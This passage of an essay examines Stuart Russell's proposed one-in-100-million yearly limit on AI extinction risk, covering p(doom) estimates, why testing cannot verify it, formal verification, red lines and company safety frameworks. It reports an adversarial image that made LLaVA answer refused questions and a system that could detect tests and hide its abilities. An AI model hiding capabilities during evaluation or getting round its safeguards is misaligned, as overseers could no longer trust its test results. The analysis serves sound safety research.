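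Russell's claim is cautious given the estimates. Three months later, OpenAI's lawyer attributed to him a risk of 1 to 3% a year, which would be one million to 30 million times the same limits.

The phrase "our AI systems" is less careful, because the estimates concern machines that nobody has built yet, or the whole course of AI development, not the chatbots now on sale. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, although the same article notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. It would be more accurate to say that, if the estimates are right, the companies' plans are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

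### Are the estimates only guesses?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can calculate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an engineer can calculate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves. There are no past extinctions by AI to count, and there is no accepted theory to calculate from. On this view, a 10% estimate is little more than a measure of how worried someone is.

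Some of the people who give these estimates doubt their accuracy. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives one is "really just making a wild guess". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in 2011 and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The estimates also shift more than measurements usually do. If Anyone Builds It reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, went from about 20% to more than 80% in two years.

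Asking for a percentage may push the answers up. Someone with no idea how large the risk is is much more likely to say 10% than 0.000001%, and Axios reported that inside AI companies a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If so, the estimates are least reliable at very small probabilities, which is where Russell's limit lies.

*If Anyone Builds It* also objects that a single number hides what the speaker expects people to do. One person may say 50% because they think nobody could prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think people could prevent it but won't. A regulator would respond very differently to these two estimates.

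Critics also suspect company leaders of exaggerating the danger, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and strict rules can keep out smaller competitors. The chip maker Nvidia accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. In the same quarrel, Amodei called one charge against him an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). When Amodei published a long essay on AI's dangers in January 2026, Fortune (2026) called it in part a "novella-length marketing message" because the remedies he proposed matched Anthropic's branding, though it did not think he was insincere. Some people also saw Hubinger's estimate as deliberate fear marketing, since it came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public.

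But a company that wants investors also has reasons to play the risk down. Musk's estimate went from 10–20% to "not zero" while his own AI business was growing, and by 2026 he described his philosophy as "Let's enjoy the ride". Exaggeration by company heads can't explain why Hinton, who doesn't run an AI company, gives a similar range. His agreement is weaker evidence than an independent estimate would be, though, because these people read and talk to one another.

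### How wrong could the estimates be?

Russell's best answer to both complaints is that the risk would exceed the limit even if the estimates were far too high. If Hubinger's 10% over ten years were a thousand times too high, the true risk would be 0.01% over ten years, or one in 100,000 per year, which is still a thousand times the limit. If the 10% applied to a whole century, the same correction would leave a risk about a hundred times the limit. The ten-year estimate would have to be a million times too high for the true risk to fall within the limit. *If Anyone Builds It* makes a similar argument without using a limit. Its authors doubt that people's p(doom) numbers are close to reality, but think that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would more than justify shutting down the whole field.

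This answer assumes that the estimates contain some information, so asking how far off they are makes sense. If 10% is no better than a number picked at random, a thousandth of it is no better either. Russell would have to rely on the burden of proof instead, which requires no estimate.

Neither reply will persuade someone who puts the risk near zero. That position takes a lot of confidence, since a limit of one in 100 million per year allows a total risk of no more than one in ten million over ten years. The AI researcher Yann LeCun's claim that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" does not go that far, because an event can be much rarer than nuclear war and still far more likely than the limit allows. But a sceptic who thinks the extinction scenarios make no sense will not accept that developers have anything to prove. Makers of ordinary products don't have to show that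 their products won't end humanity, so somebody has to show that extinction is a credible danger before the burden can fall on AI developers. The estimates help here even if the numbers are worthless, because they show that some of the people building the technology take the danger seriously.

Hassabis and Ibrahim give no probability, so the gap cannot be calculated for them. Still, a company head who calls the risk "probably non-negligible" cannot show that it is below one in 100 million. Hassabis himself, though, responded to the uncertainty by favouring "cautious optimism", with perhaps ten times as much research into the risks, because the possible benefits and harms are both huge.

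Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is the hardest for Russell to answer, because it applies to his limit as well as the estimates. If nobody can tell a 10% risk from a 0.1% risk, a regulator can't check a developer's claim to have reduced the risk to one in 100 million.

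## Could an AI developer show that the risk is so low?

No current method would let a developer show that an advanced AI system's extinction risk is below one in 100 million per year. Testing would take far too long, and mathematical proof works only for precisely stated properties of systems that engineers designed with proof in mind. Russell largely agrees, and concludes that companies should build a different kind of system.

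### Why testing is too slow

If a system has a probability *p* of failing in any one year, its chance of running for *n* years without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, so a tester needs about 3/*p* years without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *p*. If *p* is one in 100 million, that is about 300 million years.

Russell's limit makes most sense as a total for all systems. On that reading, an AI company could not shorten the test by running millions of copies at once. If 300 million copies each carried a risk of one in 100 million per year and failed independently, humanity could expect to last about four months. For all the copies together to meet the limit, each would have to be 300 million times safer, and the test would again take 300 million years. A realistic test would also have to give the systems real power over the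 world, so it could cause the disaster itself.

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that is allowed to fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour flights. With 10,000 copies being tested, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and a test with reasonable statistical error rates would take 342 years. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough, because the remaining bugs appear more and more rarely. For one program, they projected that the last bug that needed fixing would take 340,000 years to appear.

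According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), if a tester starts out knowing nothing about a program and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. Anyone who wants more confidence needs other evidence, such as the developer's record with earlier products, but these records are short. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the paper's formula puts the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A company that had released 20 safe models could claim about a 95% chance that the next one would be safe. It would need about 100 million safe models to get the chance of failure down to one in 100 million.

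Some engineering requirements are as strict as Russell's. Littlewood and Strigini mention a processor for urban trains that must fail less than once in 10¹² hours, which is almost exactly his limit converted from years to hours. Aviation is one of the industries that Russell holds up as a model. Its best-known limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, but Littlewood and Strigini note that regulators did not apply it to software faults.

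### What reactors have and AI lacks

Reactor engineers get around this problem with probabilistic risk assessment, but that method needs failure rates for components and a model of how their failures combine. Nobody has either for a neural network, which is a circuit with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers.

Without such a model, a system with a good record can still have a serious, undetected weakness. In his July 2023 testimony, Russell described Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. His research group found that an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play.

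A developer might add a second AI to watch the first. If each missed one dangerous act in 10,000 and they failed independently, both would miss only one in 100 million. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Two AI models trained on much the same text are probably even less independent.

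Reactor engineers can also assume that nobody is designing inputs to make a valve fail. In the talk that Bello transcribed, Russell described how his team made 20 or 30 invisible changes to a photograph of the Eiffel Tower and gave it to LLaVA, a model that handles images and text. The model then answered questions that its developers had trained it to refuse. A tester could try millions of ordinary photographs without finding this weakness, but an attacker can search for it directly.

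Finally, a system may recognise that it is being tested. Russell pointed out that it could try a few web addresses to check whether it is connected to the internet, and then hide what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its safety argument that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. If a system can recognise tests, passing them all is weak evidence that it is safe, because a deceptive system would pass them too.

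### Giant birds and red lines

Russell told his Paris audience that "testing is just the wrong way of thinking about this altogether". He wants formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a precisely stated requirement. He said that before 500 people take the lift to the 63rd floor, someone has calculated what loads and wind speeds the building can withstand. Airbus uses formal verification extensively on the software that flies its aircraft.

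Such calculations require understanding how the system works. Russell illustrated the problem of lacking that understanding by imagining that people had developed aviation by breeding larger and larger birds. After 30 years and hundreds of billions of dollars, the breeders have a bird with a 250-metre wingspan that can carry 100 passengers, and they apply for a licence. The Federal Aviation Administration points out that the birds keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean, and tells the breeders to come back when they can guarantee safety.

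In January 2026, Russell paraphrased the companies as saying that they don't know how to comply with any requirement on risk, so nobody may impose one. He replied that this "wouldn't go down too well for nuclear power stations", according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of the session. In Paris he had accused the companies of the sunk cost fallacy, saying they feel they must keep going because they have spent so much on systems they don't understand.

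The bird comparison is a good argument against relying on a method nobody understands, but people have often relied on animals without understanding them. For thousands of years, people used horses without being able to explain how they work. Horses killed many riders, but people knew roughly how often accidents happened, and no accident killed more than a few people. People need to understand a method when even one failure would be unacceptable, so the comparison will mainly persuade readers who already think AI might cause extinction.

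Johnson and Butler wrote in *Design for Validation*, a NASA paper, that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system to suit it. Russell draws the same lesson for AI, and has suggested that training a giant black box may not be a feasible way to build it. In his 2023 testimony, he listed alternatives, including systems that reason only within provably sound logic and systems assembled from well-defined components. The second kind would have something like the parts list that makes reactor calculations possible.

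To prove a system safe, a developer would also need a criterion for which systems are dangerous, and Russell had admitted in the same testimony that nobody could write one. The figure of one in 100 million is not such a criterion, because it doesn't specify what an engineer should check in a particular system. If regulators enforced the figure anyway, they would also keep out every safe system whose developer couldn't prove it was safe.

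For now, Russell proposes red lines, specific behaviours a system must never show. His examples include copying itself, breaking into other computers and advising terrorists on biological weapons. If a system crossed one, its developer would have to withdraw it from the market and might pay a fine. Red lines are easier to define than "safe", and almost everyone would agree with them. But Russell calls them necessary but not sufficient, since a system could cross none of them and still be dangerous. He expects much of the benefit to come from the research developers would have to do to predict and control their systems.

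### Guaranteed safe AI

Russell and his co-authors set out a more general approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), in which a guarantee has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does.

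For an AI that controls an insulin pump, for example, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, and the specification would set a level that blood sugar must not fall below. The verifier might then show that the chance of a violation is below one in a million per year.

It is much harder to do this for extinction. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, which may not match reality. The pump's description has to cover some physiology, but a general-purpose system's has to cover every way the system could help to kill everyone, including through biology, computer networks and the people it persuades. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* partly answers this objection by arguing that the world model only has to be detailed enough for the specification and the intended use, and that it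 can err on the side of caution where feasible. That helps most when the use is narrow, so it helps less with AGI, which is general by definition.

The total risk is roughly the risk if the world model is right, plus the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the risk in that case. Suppose the annual risk is one in a billion if the model is right, as given by the proof, and one in 1,000 if the model has missed something important. To keep the total below one in 100 million, the chance of having missed something must be below about one in 110,000. It is hard to see how anyone could justify that much confidence in a model of human society.

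### Thresholds that inform decisions

A limit might still be useful as a guide even if nobody can show that a system meets it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish risk thresholds, which state how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be, from capability thresholds, which state what a model may be able to do before its developer must add safeguards. Risk thresholds are better in principle, but capabilities are easier to measure. They recommend choosing a risk threshold first, working out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and relying mainly on those capabilities to decide whether to release a model.

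On this approach, risk thresholds inform decisions but don't determine them. Koessler and colleagues note that US nuclear regulators use risk thresholds similarly, to work out which safety measures are adequate. One of the researchers' reasons for caution is that a strict numerical rule rewards developers for artificially low estimates. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that a government-run project could partly address this by having a separate team estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage.

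Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the thresholds. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, likewise thought that in a democracy engineers should measure risks and let others decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West recount in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that Starr proposed a design target for nuclear power of a one in 100 million risk of death per person per year. (The passage they quote also gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million people, which would be one in ten million.) An extinction risk of one in 100 million per year would add the same amount to everyone's risk of death, so Russell's number has a nuclear precedent of a sort. But Starr was counting individual deaths, and his target gave no extra weight to everyone dying at once.

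A developer can also present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes three common kinds of argument: that the model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies have borrowed the term from safety engineering without keeping its meaning, because a safety case means little until society has decided how safe a system must be. Unlike Russell, whose main worry is extinction, they regard that risk as speculative and accuse AI companies of using it to justify weaker standards.

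### What companies commit to

Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies in December 2025. None of the companies stated the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or did economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but set none for loss of control. Google DeepMind said its thresholds for misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, were exploratory and had no explicit criteria for acceptable risk.

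Anthropic's August 2026 report comes closer to a safety case. It bases its argument on eight main claims, including that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Either label could cover probabilities thousands of times higher than Russell's limit.

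Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. A safety argument that relies on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable.

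Even capability thresholds can be hard to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

### Should the law require it?

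The main laws on advanced AI regulate procedure and set no maximum probability of extinction. Companies can comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a safety framework that meets certain criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to stay vague, since the state could enforce a promise to keep the risk below one in 100 million.

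New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. In November 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlined a stricter law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. His proposal is closer to the procedure Russell wants, but it doesn't set a numerical limit either.

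If no developer could show that it had met the limit, the limit would act as a ban and delay the benefits of AGI. Russell estimates these benefits at about $14 quadrillion, the present value of using AGI to raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living. At a 5% discount rate, each year of delay would cost roughly $700 trillion. A 10% chance of extinction means an expected loss of a tenth of the total, or $1.4 quadrillion. A two-year delay that removed this risk would therefore cost about as much as it saved, not counting any deaths.

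The same calculation does not support a limit as strict as Russell's. Removing a risk of one in 100,000 would be worth $140 billion, or about two hours of delay. To justify waiting longer, one has to put a high value on the lives at stake, and probably on future generations.

Some critics argue that regulation made nuclear reactors so slow and expensive to build that countries went on burning coal, which kills far more people through air pollution. They warn that strict AI rules could likewise delay new medicines. Russell replies with the example of Boeing, which he says persuaded the US government to let it introduce the 737 Max without the usual long certification. Two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. Stellar Moments reports that he put the total cost at about $80 billion and said the US had lost its lead in commercial aviation to Airbus.

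The Boeing example shows that weak regulation can cost a company more than strict regulation would have. But Boeing had certified many aircraft under the normal rules, whereas no AI company knows how to show that its risk is as low as one in 100 million. Russell is asking companies to stop until they find a new way to build their product, which is asking much more than certification.

Others worry that if the US stops, China will build AGI first. Russell answers that China has "maybe the strictest AI regulation in the world". That is a good reply to people who want no regulation at all, but strict rules on AI in general are not a limit on extinction risk. Khlaaf and Myers West point out, more usefully, that the US developed its nuclear risk thresholds during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry does not rule out strict standards. They add that unreliable AI in weapons and infrastructure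 would weaken the US.

Criminals and hostile states would not apply for a licence. Because only a few companies can make advanced chips, Russell proposes dealing with these groups through the hardware. Future chips would run only software that came with a proof of its safety, which the chip could check quickly. Russell admits that the switch would be "a huge lift" for governments, industry and users, and it would depend on proofs that nobody can yet write for advanced AI. He suggests starting with a simpler check, in which the chip only verifies that the software carries an authorised producer's digital signature.
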